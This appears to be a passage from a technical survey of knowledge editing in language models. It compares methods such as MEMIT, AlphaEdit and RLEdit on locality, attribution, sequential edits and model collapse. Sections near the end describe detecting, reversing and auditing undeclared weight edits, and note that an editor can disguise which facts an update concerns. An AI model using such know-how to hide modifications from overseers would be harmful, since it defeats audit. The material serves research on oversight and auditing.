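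Wei Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection doesn't fully determine how much unrelated knowledge is preserved. The new measures are also somewhat circular, because they record changes to the model's output and MEMIT's penalty limits changes to a layer's output, so the two were likely to agree to some extent.

### How the comparison of methods changes

Wei Liu and colleagues then ran ten editing methods on Llama 3, again with 2,000 edits. These are five of them:

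| Method | CounterFact, edit success | CounterFact, neighbourhood score | CounterFact, same top token | zsRE, token match | zsRE, same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.6% | 89.3% | 100% | 38.6% | 100% |
| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 97.7% | 39.3% | 53.1% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| PMET | 99.2% | 83.9% | 61.2% | 47.8% | 13.1% |
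| RLEdit | 57.8% | 49.2% | 2.6% | 36.7% | 1.7% |

On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT are half a point apart on the usual score but 5.6 points apart on top-token agreement. On zsRE, AlphaEdit is ahead of MEMIT on token match but 13 points behind on top-token agreement. The two measures differ most for RLEdit. Its token match on zsRE is within two points of the unedited model's, but its top token is the same as that model's on fewer than 2% of the questions.

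Locality has to be interpreted together with edit success. For example, WISE preserved 97.7% of the top tokens on CounterFact largely because it had hardly edited anything.

AlphaEdit's low rank needs two qualifications. On GPT-2 XL with zsRE, it kept slightly more top tokens than MEMIT (73.0% against 70.6%). More importantly, Wei Liu and colleagues made all 2,000 edits to each model in one batch, because sequential edits change the old keys, which would have obscured the effect of $\lambda$. But AlphaEdit and RLEdit were designed for sequential edits. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, and AlphaEdit had a higher neighbourhood score than MEMIT (77.2% against 70.1%). The single-batch result therefore doesn't show which method preserves more over a sequence of edits.

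Wei Liu and colleagues also argue that a method's locality should be fairly similar across datasets. Top-token agreement ranked the ten methods almost identically on CounterFact and zsRE ($\tau = 0.97$), while the usual scores gave unrelated rankings ($\tau = -0.09$). But the usual scores are a ranking score on one dataset and token match on the other, so their disagreement is unsurprising. Exact match, which is the same score on both datasets, gave $\tau = 0.28$, so top-token agreement is still more consistent, but by a smaller margin.

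### Is every change damage?

A change in the next token can be harmless. For example, the model may start its answer with "The" instead of the name, or replace a word with a synonym. Some changes are desirable because they follow from the edit or correct an old mistake.

Much of the change measured on zsRE is probably harmless. Llama 3 is a chat model, and the edits teach it to answer a question with only a name. If it used to begin with a few introductory words, its first token will now differ on almost every question, even if its answer is the same. Exact matches on the unrelated questions rose from 0.2% before editing to 5.2% at the usual $\lambda$, which fits this explanation. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences in which the next word is more often the answer itself, and far fewer top tokens changed there. RLEdit's 1.7% on zsRE is therefore weak evidence that it destroyed 98%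 of the model's knowledge, although its 2.6% on CounterFact is harder to explain this way.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, provide another way to check. They made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 and compared its top predictions with the original model's at every token of the dataset's answer, which covers more than the single position used by Wei Liu and colleagues. They also measured general ability on five standard benchmarks:

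| Method | CounterFact, same predictions | CounterFact, general ability | zsRE, same predictions | zsRE, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 62.1% | 100% | 62.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 15.8% | 25.5% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| UltraEdit | 6.4% | 60.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| LocFT-BF | 1.9% | 41.9% | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| KLOD | 44.8% | 60.8% | 86.5% | 61.4% |

LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method with near-perfect edit success, changed almost all of the model's predictions about neighbouring subjects. The model's general ability also fell by 20 points on CounterFact, so at least some of that change was damage. On zsRE, half of the predictions changed with no loss of general ability. These changes could be harmless differences in style, or damage to specific facts that the benchmarks don't cover. UltraEdit's CounterFact results are similarly ambiguous.

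KLOD is a fine-tuning method that stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 0.85, and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. This improves locality, but on CounterFact the edits generalised to 47.4% of rewordings, compared with 55.8% for LocFT-BF. Raising the threshold to 1 increased generalisation to 62.4% but cut locality to 19.5%.

Jeong and colleagues also counted how many of the changed predictions had switched to a token from the edit's new answer. With KLOD's two preservation penalties removed, 98% of the CounterFact predictions changed, but only 19% of all predictions switched to such a token. On zsRE, 49% changed and only 0.09% of all predictions switched to such a token. The neighbourhood comparison checks only whether the model prefers the new answer, so it can miss most of these changes. Some of the other changed predictions may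 have switched to answers from other edits in the same run, which would still be damage.

The objection limits what these measures can prove, but it doesn't make the usual scores adequate. If the next-token probabilities barely change, the edit probably hasn't changed that answer, but if they change a lot, someone has to read the answers to find out whether the facts changed too.

### A locality test to run

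The sample should include questions at several distances from the edit, because the customary neighbours can look fine while the subject's other facts are lost:

| Distance from the edit | Example after moving the tower to Rome | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different relation | The Eiffel Tower was completed in the year | An edit that responds to the subject's name alone |
| Neighbour, with the edit stated first | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in the city of | Loud facts |
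| Neighbour with the same old answer | The Louvre is in the city of | Spread to similar subjects |
| Subject that already had the new answer | The Colosseum is in the city of | Disturbed knowledge about the new answer |
| Unrelated text | A question about chemistry | General drift |

For relations with several correct answers, such as a person's siblings, the sample should also include the answers the edit didn't mention. Hsueh and colleagues describe tests that count how many of these answers the model neglects after an edit.

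*Beyond Local Edits* suggests a way to avoid writing such questions. It adds random noise to the vectors of the edit prompt's tokens and checks whether the original and edited models still produce similar hidden states. This can generate any number of test cases, at any distance from the edit prompt. But a prompt with slight noise on "Eiffel Tower" may still mean the Eiffel Tower, and then the edited model should respond differently from the original. Without readable questions, evaluators can't tell which changes were wrong, so this method works better as a supplement to written questions.

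Asking one question per row for each of 1,000 edits gives each row a margin of error of at most 3.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. Using all ten CounterFact neighbours of each edit adds less precision than ten independent questions would, because the neighbours share the edited fact's original answer and tend to fail together. The tester should remove questions whose answers depend on another edit in the run.

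The unedited model answers every question first, and its answers become the reference. A useful report then gives, for each row of the table:

- the share of questions with the same top token, on the plain prompt and on the prompt format that users will see;
- the median and 95th percentile of the KL divergence, because an average can hide a few badly damaged questions;
- the share of freely written answers that a judge model finds different in meaning from the original answers, with a count of how many now give the edit's new answer.

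A control run helps to separate damage to other knowledge from changes in style. The tester uses the same method to "insert" an equal number of answers that the model already gives. No fact should change in that run, so its scores measure the effect of the answer format and the editing process alone. Only changes in scores beyond that level are evidence that the new facts disturbed old ones.

Locality results should appear beside edit success and generalisation for the same run, along with the number of edits and the batch size. The ranking of AlphaEdit and MEMIT reversed when the batch size changed, so a locality score reported without the batch size can't be compared with scores from other work.

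## Explaining what an edit changed inside the model

After an edit, an operator can show an overseer that the model now answers "Rome". The overseer may also want to know which parts of the model produce that answer, whether the model still contains the old answer, and whether the weights contain undeclared edits.

Plausible explanations are easy to find, so they need a test. If an explanation names a component, intervening on that component should change the answer as predicted, and an equal intervention elsewhere should not. Many studies omit the intervention elsewhere. Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiment shows why it matters. Intervening on a single head succeeded for five heads, none of which had scored well on the probe meant to locate truthfulness.

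### Attribution before and after an edit

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao and colleagues compared edited models with the originals, component by component. They edited GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE. At each layer, they took the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt and measured how much the output $c$ of the attention or feed-forward part changed the log-probability of an answer $y$:

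$$A(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h), \qquad \text{change} = A_{\text{edited}}(y) - A_{\text{original}}(y).$$

The probabilities come from treating an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one, a shortcut called the logit lens. If the attention output of layer 30 raises the probability of "Rome" from 1% to 4%, its score is $\log 4 = 1.39$. If that score was 0.10 before the edit, the change is 1.29.

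Cao and colleagues averaged these changes over about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method, and found similar patterns for all four methods on both models:

- Attention in the middle-to-late layers provided most of the added support for the new answer.
- Attention and feed-forward parts in the middle layers together suppressed the old answer.
- The residual stream in late layers seemed to gather both effects, although this is only an inference from the trends.

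Part of this result follows from how the scores are defined. Each score starts from the hidden state where the previous one ended, so the scores of all components add up to the total change in log-probability between the first layer and the last. If an edit makes "Rome" more likely, the scores for "Rome" must rise in some components, and the measurement can only show which ones.

The scores also cover only the last token of the prompt. ROME changes what a feed-forward layer returns at the subject's last token, and attention then has to carry the result to the prompt's last token. The scores therefore attribute the edit to attention, even though it was made in the feed-forward layer. IKE changes no weights and shows a similar pattern, so the pattern may just reflect how these models normally produce an answer.

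### Steering the layers that the attribution names

Attribution only observes the model, so the intervention comes from MEGA, the steering method that Cao and colleagues built on it. MEGA collects activations from two sets of prompts, one representing the current answer and one the desired answer. It learns a linear map from the first set to the second and applies the map in a range of layers while the model runs, without changing the weights. A scope detector switches the map on only for prompts close to the edit.

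Cao and colleagues tried MEGA on different layers and components of GPT2-XL, which has layers 0 to 47. These are the edit success rates on 120 CounterFact edits:

| Layers steered | Attention output | Residual stream after attention | Feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 18.3% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| 15–40 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 3.3% |
| 22–47 | 89.2% | 99.2% | 4.2% |
| 0–16 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
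| 20–36 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 2.5% |
| 31–47 | 22.5% | 100% | 1.7% |

The first column is good evidence about location, because steering the attention output works in the layers identified by attribution and works badly in an equally wide window at the start or very end of the model. The failure of feed-forward steering is also consistent with the attribution. The middle column, the version Cao and colleagues recommend, is much weaker evidence about location, because steering layers 31–47 works as well as steering layers 15–40. Late in the model, the residual stream is already nearly the output, so changing it there should always work.

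However, all these experiments steer an unedited model. They show that attention is a good place to impose a new answer, but not that it carries the new answer after a ROME edit. Testing that would require restoring the original attention outputs in a ROME-edited model to see whether "Paris" comes back, then doing the same in other layers.

MEGA did well on CounterFact. On GPT2-XL it had 99% edit success, 93% generalisation and 87% locality, and it kept the new answer in 100% of cases where a prompt contradicted it, compared with 36% for ROME. SAKE, an earlier steering method that changes only the last layer, came close, with 99%, 85% and 83% on the first three scores and 99% on the contradicting prompts. Knowing where the new answer shows up was not enough to make its consequences follow, though. On the popular-subject part of RippleEdits, which tests those consequences, MEGA averaged 42%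 on Llama 2, below ROME's 50%.

### Do edited facts travel differently from learned ones?

*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* criticizes causal tracing for following the old answer when the purpose of an edit is to install a new one. The paper ran 10,000 prompts through an unedited LLaMA 7B and tracked the ranks of both answers with the logit lens. In the low layers, the old answer rose in rank at the last subject token, while the new one barely moved. In the middle layers, both rose at the end of the prompt, as if attention were retrieving every answer of the right type. In the high layers, the old answer gained probability and the new one fell back.

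The paper's method, JEEP, therefore edits feed-forward layers in the low and high regions and leaves the middle alone. It searches for the two target values together, because separate searches interfered with each other. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the combined scores were:

| Layers edited | Combined score | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low only | 84.1 | 98.4% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
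| High only | 66.3 | 89.8% | 56.6% | 60.7% |
| Both (JEEP) | 85.9 | 99.8% | 85.4% | 75.7% |

Editing the high layers as well adds 1.8 points, mostly by improving generalisation. This supports editing a second region, but it doesn't show that the high layers are the right choice, because the main experiments never edit the middle layers, which are unnecessary according to the explanation. If editing the low and middle layers together also reached 85.9, the explanation would have contributed nothing.

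For STEAM, Jeong and colleagues compared the edited fact in each of 1,000 CounterFact edits with facts the model had already learned about the same new answer. Plots of the hidden states showed that, starting in the middle layers, the edited fact followed a separate path. The logit lens showed the probability of the new answer rising gradually for learned facts but jumping in the middle layers for edited ones. The researchers conclude that the edit is a shortcut that bypasses the model's normal reasoning.

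The contrast in the curves could come partly from averaging. ROME makes every edit in the same layer, so the jumps in the individual curves line up and their average is steep. The curves for learned facts may each jump just as sharply but in different layers, which would make their average slope gently. Plotting single facts, or aligning each curve at its steepest point, would show whether this is the case.

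STEAM's penalty intervenes on this path in layers 13 to 17. The hidden states moved closer to those of the learned facts and portability improved slightly, both of which fit the explanation. But the main experiments lack the obvious control of pulling the states equally hard towards facts about some other answer.

### What remains of the old answer

A model can return to its old answer even after an edit that passes the usual tests. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a short text, such as the Wikipedia summary of the old answer, before the edit prompt. With that summary, Llama 3 gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit and 55.0% after ROME. The dataset keeps only cases in which such a text had brought the old answer back, so these rates don't apply to edits in general.

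To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the added text, then copied single hidden states from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying the state at the last subject token in early layers made the new answer less likely. Copying the state at the end of the prompt in later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. The second result is nearly guaranteed, since the late state at that position determines the output. More usefully, the logit lens showed that some late attention layers increased support for the old answer while feed-forward layers reduced it.

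When text about the old answer is added to the prompt, the edited model can switch back to that answer. Xie and colleagues attribute this to old knowledge in particular attention heads, but the heads may just be copying the answer from the added text. Adding text about a third answer instead would help test this. If the model switched to that answer equally often, the heads would be copying from the prompt rather than retrieving stored knowledge.

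Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, measured how strongly the old answer persists when the edit is only in the prompt. The new fact greatly raised the new answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, but the old answer's logit hardly fell. In one case, the edit makes English the official language of France:

| | "French" | "English" | Gap | "French" is more likely by a factor of |
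|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 19.266 | 12.211 | 7.055 | about 1,160 |
| With the edit in the prompt | 17.578 | 17.062 | 0.516 | about 1.7 |

The edit closed nearly all of the gap and still failed. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded no effect at all.

Their remedy, DeCK, runs the model with and without the edit and subtracts a fraction of the second log-probability from the first:

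$$\text{score}(w) = \log P_{\text{with edit}}(w) - 0.2\,\log P_{\text{without edit}}(w).$$

In the example, the lead of "French" changes from 0.516 to $0.516 - 0.2 \times 7.055 = -0.895$, so "English" now scores higher. DeCK also boosts words related to the edit and ignores words with less than 1% of the top word's probability. On MQuAKE, it raised IKE's accuracy with Llama 3 from 31.6% to 54.7%, with about 1.6 times the delay. But on Llama 2 13B, raising the fraction from 0.2 to 0.5 cut accuracy from 84.6% to 48.5%, below that of IKE without DeCK.

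DeCK shows that the old answer's remaining score blocks many of these edits, but not where in the model that score comes from. The old answer is expected to persist when the weights are unchanged.

### Finding and undoing an edit from the weights

Earlier detectors needed a list of possibly edited facts, which an overseer may not have. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a classifier on the last hidden state and the 1,000 highest output probabilities for 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. In a control test, the same classifier performed at chance when its inputs came from the unedited model, so it wasn't relying on differences between the facts themselves. For edits made in the prompt, *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) reached F1 scores above 80% with only the ten highest probabilities.

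In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked from the edited weights without any list. To identify the new answer, they made 600 single edits and trained one layer of the model to output each edit's new answer when that edit's matrix was in place. They always used the same five meaningless tokens as input, so the information had to come from the matrix.

To undo an edit, they split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces with singular value decomposition, which orders the pieces by size:

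$$W' = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

A ROME edit is itself a rank-one matrix, and a large one, so it should dominate the first few pieces. In GPT2-XL, the first piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98). Youssef and colleagues deleted the top pieces and checked whether the model's next token was the original one again:

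| Model, edited with ROME | New answer named correctly | Pieces deleted | Original output restored | Edit still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

This study comes closer to the standard than most of the others. Deleting the named pieces removes the edit, and doing the same to unedited matrices changes much less. Across 16 settings, with 0 to 15 pieces deleted, GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations of unrelated text with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. This difference can also be used to detect edits, though it was smaller in Llama 3 (1.84 against 1.36). To complete the test, the study would also need to delete an equal number of smaller pieces from the edited matrix.

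This has two practical problems. The table reports the number of pieces that worked best, but an overseer without the original outputs couldn't check which number that was. The 600 training edits started from the original model, so whoever made them already had the unedited matrix.

Edits made with other methods are harder to interpret. The tracer identified the new answer for fewer than 3% of AlphaEdit's edits, and restoring 64% of the outputs in Llama 3 after those edits required deleting 2,162 pieces. For single MEMIT edits, the best reversal rate was 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral.

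An overseer who has the weights from before and after can do much better. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, use the update formula itself. ROME's weight change is $\Delta = r(C^{-1}k)^T / (k^TC^{-1}k)$, so multiplying by $C$ cancels the inverse and leaves

$$\Delta C = \frac{r\,k^T}{k^TC^{-1}k}.$$

Every row is now a multiple of the edited subject's key. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the second row of ROME's update was $(0.4, 1.6)$ and $C$ had diagonal entries 4 and 1. Their product is $(1.6, 1.6)$, a multiple of the new key, $(1,1)$. For a batch of edits, each row is a combination of all the edited keys. Sun and colleagues compute a key for each subject on a candidate list and rank the subjects by how much of their key lies in the span of these rows.

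For batches of 10 to 100 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, this method recovered 93% to 100% of the edited subjects on three models. Comparing only the two models' outputs found 43% to 69% of the subjects in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 at 100 edits. The relation was harder to recover because the keys hardly contain it. To find it, Sun and colleagues looked for the prompt whose answer had become much more certain. Their first guess was right for about half of the CounterFact edits and at most 40% of the zsRE edits. The candidate lists always included the true subject and prompt, which a real overseer couldn't guarantee.

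The same method is a privacy risk if the edit was meant to erase personal information, but Sun and colleagues also propose using it to audit edits. The rank of a MEMIT update normally equals the number of edited facts. If an operator declares 100 edits but the weight difference has rank 130 after allowing for rounding, the declaration is probably incomplete. A matching rank is weaker evidence that the declaration is accurate, because an editor can disguise which subjects an update concerns.

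## Applying many edits in sequence

Each edit in a sequence changes weights that earlier edits have already altered, so damage can build up. Yang and colleagues observed this when they used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 on 100 QAEdit questions, in five successive batches of 20. After each batch, they retested all the earlier ones. Scores on the first batch were high at first but dropped sharply after later batches were added. MEMIT also quickly became less effective at adding new facts.

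As edits accumulate, the model eventually stops producing usable text. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 a school arithmetic problem whose answer is 366. After ten ROME edits to unrelated facts, the model still solved it. After 50, it multiplied three by three and answered 9. After 100, it showed the "muting effect", in which a model answers with an empty string or random characters. ROME, MEMIT and PMET all caused the muting effect after 10,000 successive edits.

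A model can also blend two edits into one wrong answer. *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model edited to answer "Swan River" when asked about the water by Smith Mountain Dam, and then "Smith River" for a rewording of the same question. It answered "Smithan River". The paper presents this as interference between two pieces of knowledge, but it is a failed correction, because the two edits contradict each other.

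### Growing weights and overlapping keys

One cause is visible in the weights. Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, tracked the norm of an edited matrix in Llama 2 7B, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Both of them also worked on the 2024 study, which measured the same model's accuracy on MMLU, so the results can go side by side (the edits may not have been the same ones):

| Edits so far | ROME, norm | ROME, MMLU | MEMIT, norm | MEMIT, MMLU |
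|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 45.9% | 117 | 45.9% |
| 10 | 118 | 45.7% | 117 | 45.7% |
| 50 | 143 | 27.0% | 118 | 45.7% |
| 100 | 269 | 0.1% | 122 | 44.3% |
| 500 | – | – | 6,307 | 0% |
| 1,000 | – | – | 9,291 | 0% |

A matrix with much larger weights produces much larger vectors, which can overwhelm everything else in the residual stream. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero means the model no longer gives valid answers.

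The norm grows so fast with MEMIT that the later edits must have been far larger than the first hundred. If they had been the same size, the norm after 500 edits would have been between about 140 and 210, depending on how far the edits pointed in the same direction. A likely reason for the larger edits is that MEMIT searches for each new target on a model that is already damaged, so it has to make a bigger change to produce the answer.

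Overlapping keys explain how a model loses earlier edits. ROME limits the disturbance to the keys in its Wikipedia sample, which doesn't contain the keys of previous edits. If an edit with key $k_b$ and residual $r_b$ follows an edit with key $k_a$, the output for $k_a$ changes by

$$r_b\,\frac{k_b^TC^{-1}k_a}{k_b^TC^{-1}k_b}.$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, $C$ has diagonal entries 4 and 1. If $k_a = (1,1)$ and $k_b = (0,1)$, the fraction is 1, so the second edit changes the first fact's output by the full amount meant for the second fact, even though the keys are 45 degrees apart.

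### The inconsistent keys in ROME's code

Some of ROME's early collapses had a simpler cause, an inconsistency in the original code. The update formula should use the key averaged over random texts, $\bar k$, throughout, but the code used the key from the bare prompt, $k$, in some places. This made the denominator $\bar k^TC^{-1}k$, which can come close to zero when the two keys differ.

In the example, using the averaged key $\bar k = (1,1)$ throughout gives a denominator of 1.25. If the bare prompt's key were $(1,-0.2)$, mixing the two keys would give 0.05. The update would then be 25 times as large, and one such edit could wreck a model. R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere.

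Yang and colleagues used R-ROME for all the results they label "ROME". R-ROME still failed after 1,000 edits, so the bug it fixes explains sudden collapses after a single edit but not gradual ones.

### A thousand successive edits on QAEdit

For their main sequential test, they chose 1,000 questions that all three unedited models had answered wrongly, and edited them in one at a time. These are the results for Llama 3, under the customary test (teacher forcing and matching tokens) and the realistic one (free generation and a judge):

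| Method | Edit success, customary | Edit success, realistic | Locality, customary | Locality, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 92.5% | 22.9% | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| WISE | 52.6% | 7.2% | 74.3% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 36.8% | 2.2% | 100% | 100% |
| R-ROME | 3.4% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning has the highest edit success, but its locality of 0.4% makes the model unusable. Fine-tuning did better on Llama 2, with 53.1% edit success and 7.2% locality. GRACE, by contrast, preserves every unrelated answer because its stored edits so rarely take effect.

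Yang and colleagues then varied the batch size. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 facts in a single batch and got sharply worse as the batches shrank, while fine-tuning did best with one fact at a time and got worse as the batches grew. None of these settings reached 30%.

They tentatively suggest that MEMIT computes a target for each fact separately before merging them, whereas fine-tuning reduces the average loss of a batch and can neglect individual facts. Another reason, specific to MEMIT, is that its formula balances all the keys in a batch against each other, and a single batch starts from an undamaged model with no earlier edits to overwrite.

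Batching is probably not what makes fine-tuning fail, because LocFT-BF also groups its updates and still works. LocFT-BF trains breadth-first, so a fact missed in one update can be picked up in a later pass. The fine-tuning in the QAEdit test never returned to earlier batches.

### AlphaEdit: changing only unused directions

MEMIT trades new facts against old knowledge in one objective. Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, to avoid the trade by restricting where a change can go. Suppose a matrix $P$ removes from any vector the part that lies in directions the old keys use. Then $PK_0 = 0$, and a weight change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves every old output as it was:

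$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0.$$

To find $P$, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of the Wikipedia estimate of $K_0K_0^T$. An eigenvector $u$ with eigenvalue zero is orthogonal to every old key, because $u^TK_0K_0^Tu$ is the sum of the squared dot products between $u$ and the old keys. The projection is $P = \hat U\hat U^T$, where the columns of $\hat U$ are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. $P$ depends only on the model, so AlphaEdit computes it once and reuses it for all later edits.

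With old knowledge protected this way, the objective needs only three terms. They cover the new facts, the size of the change, and the keys $K_p$ of previous edits:

$$\text{minimise } \|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with $R = V_1 - WK_1$ as before, gives

$$(\Delta P K_1 - R)K_1^TP + \Delta P + \Delta P K_pK_p^TP = 0,$$

and collecting the terms in $\Delta P$ gives the update:

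$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = \Delta P = R K_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}.$$

In two dimensions, let the only old key be $(2,0)$, so that old keys lie along the first axis. Then $K_0K_0^T$ has diagonal entries 4 and 0, and $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. Let $W$ be the identity again, with new key $(1,1)$, target $(1,3)$ and no previous edits:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

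The old key still returns $(2,0)$. The new key's second output rises from 1 to 2, halfway to the target, because the second term penalises large changes.

MEMIT's formula does at least as well here. It gives a change with a single entry of 2 in the same place, which also leaves the old key unaffected and reaches the target of 3. MEMIT already uses directions that no old key uses. The two methods differ in directions that old keys use a little, where MEMIT applies a graded penalty and AlphaEdit either allows or blocks the change.

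AlphaEdit counts a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01, because real eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero. The protection is therefore approximate, and small disturbances can add up over thousands of edits. The protection also covers only the kinds of text in the sample. Llama 3's locality on CounterFact fell from 89% to 68% after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, which would not happen if the protection covered the neighbouring subjects.

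### PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with two other ways of restraining MEMIT's changes. PRUNE shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated change. RECT keeps only the weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights. Each cell gives edit success, generalisation and locality in per cent, after 2,000 edits in batches of 100:

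| Method | Llama 3, CounterFact | Llama 3, zsRE | GPT-J, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 34.6 / 31.3 / 18.5 | 94.9 / 90.2 / 30.4 |
| PRUNE | 68.3 / 64.8 / 49.8 | 24.8 / 23.9 / 20.7 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.0 |
| RECT | 66.1 / 63.6 / 61.4 | 86.1 / 80.5 / 31.7 | 96.4 / 91.2 / 27.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 91.1 / 32.6 | 99.8 / 96.0 / 28.3 |

AlphaEdit's lead is large on Llama 3 and small on GPT-J, where MEMIT still worked. RECT prevents MEMIT's failure on one dataset but not the other, and PRUNE severely degrades GPT-J's performance on zsRE. Fang and colleagues also added their projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, and report that editing scores improved by 28% on average. These results come from AlphaEdit's developers, who may have tuned the competing methods less carefully.

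### AlphaEdit beyond 2,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the official code. Their scores for edit success, generalisation and locality after 2,000 edits nearly matched the original scores on all three models. Edit success on CounterFact was 99.3% for Llama 3 and 99.8% for GPT-J.

They then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, edit success was between 48% and 49% on all four models, which is chance level for a score that compares two answers. At 10,000, it was back up to 69.4% on Llama 3 and 97.8% on GPT-J. They suggest that the edits had filled the unused directions, but leave open whether GPT-J's recovery was real.

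After 5,000 edits, GPT-J failed on almost 2,600 of them. After 10,000, it failed on only about 220, assuming the test covered every edit, which fits the reported margin of error. This is hard to believe, because more than 2,300 lost edits would have had to start working again without anybody repeating them. One of the two measurements is probably wrong, so 5,000 edits is not a reliable limit for AlphaEdit.

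AlphaEdit also does not work well on every model. It reached 99.8% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but only 45.3% on Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, while AlphaEdit's formula assumes that the change arrives unaltered. Their result of 48.9% on Phi-3 is less informative, because the test itself may not have worked on that model. Before any editing, Phi-3 already preferred the false answer in 46.4% of cases, compared with 8% to 22% for the models that AlphaEdit's inventors used.

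The UltraEdit paper has a longer comparison, in which Gu and colleagues made 20,000 edits in batches of 100 (17,000 for WikiBigEdit, a dataset of changes to Wikidata). The cells give edit success under the customary test:

| Model and dataset | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, zsRE | 74.3% | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3, WikiBigEdit | 63.2% | 75.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3, FEVER | 6.4% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
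| GPT-J, zsRE | 50.2% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-J, FEVER | 1.9% | 14.3% | 97.5% |

Compared with the 2,000-edit test, AlphaEdit's success on zsRE is about 20 points lower on Llama 3 and half as high on GPT-J. It fails completely on FEVER. Every FEVER edit inserts one of a few labels, so thousands of residuals probably point in similar directions. Such changes add up, according to Chen and colleagues' overlap formula. Nobody has tested this explanation.

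AlphaEdit scored zero on Mistral in all three datasets. These scores are weak evidence about the method, because its code comes with no settings for Mistral, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper on surface compliance.

### Sparser updates and protected edits

Li and Chu found that most of each MEMIT update is unnecessary. Over 500 edits to Llama 2, they kept only 20% of the numbers in each update and set the rest to zero. Scores didn't drop, whether they kept the largest 20% or a random 20%. The random result suggests that much of the benefit comes from making smaller changes, whichever weights they affect. Random selection is also close to the control missing from the evaluation of NMKE's mask.

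Dropping numbers only slowed the decline, so AdaEdit splits each update into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition, keeps the largest, sets the small entries of their vectors to zero, and rebuilds the update from what is left. It also computes its targets from feed-forward states alone, because these targets differed more from fact to fact than targets computed from the whole hidden state. In the 500-edit test, the rebuilt updates preserved performance much better than either way of dropping numbers.

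Xu and colleagues protect earlier edits instead of old knowledge. Their method, KDE (Knowledge Decoupling Editing), works on a side copy of one matrix, as WISE does. Like MEND, it uses the form of a layer's gradient, $\delta x^T$, where $x$ is the layer's input. KDE stores a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of $B$, that span the inputs of all earlier edits. From each new gradient $G$ it subtracts the part along them:

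$$G_{\text{new}} = G - G\,BB^T.$$

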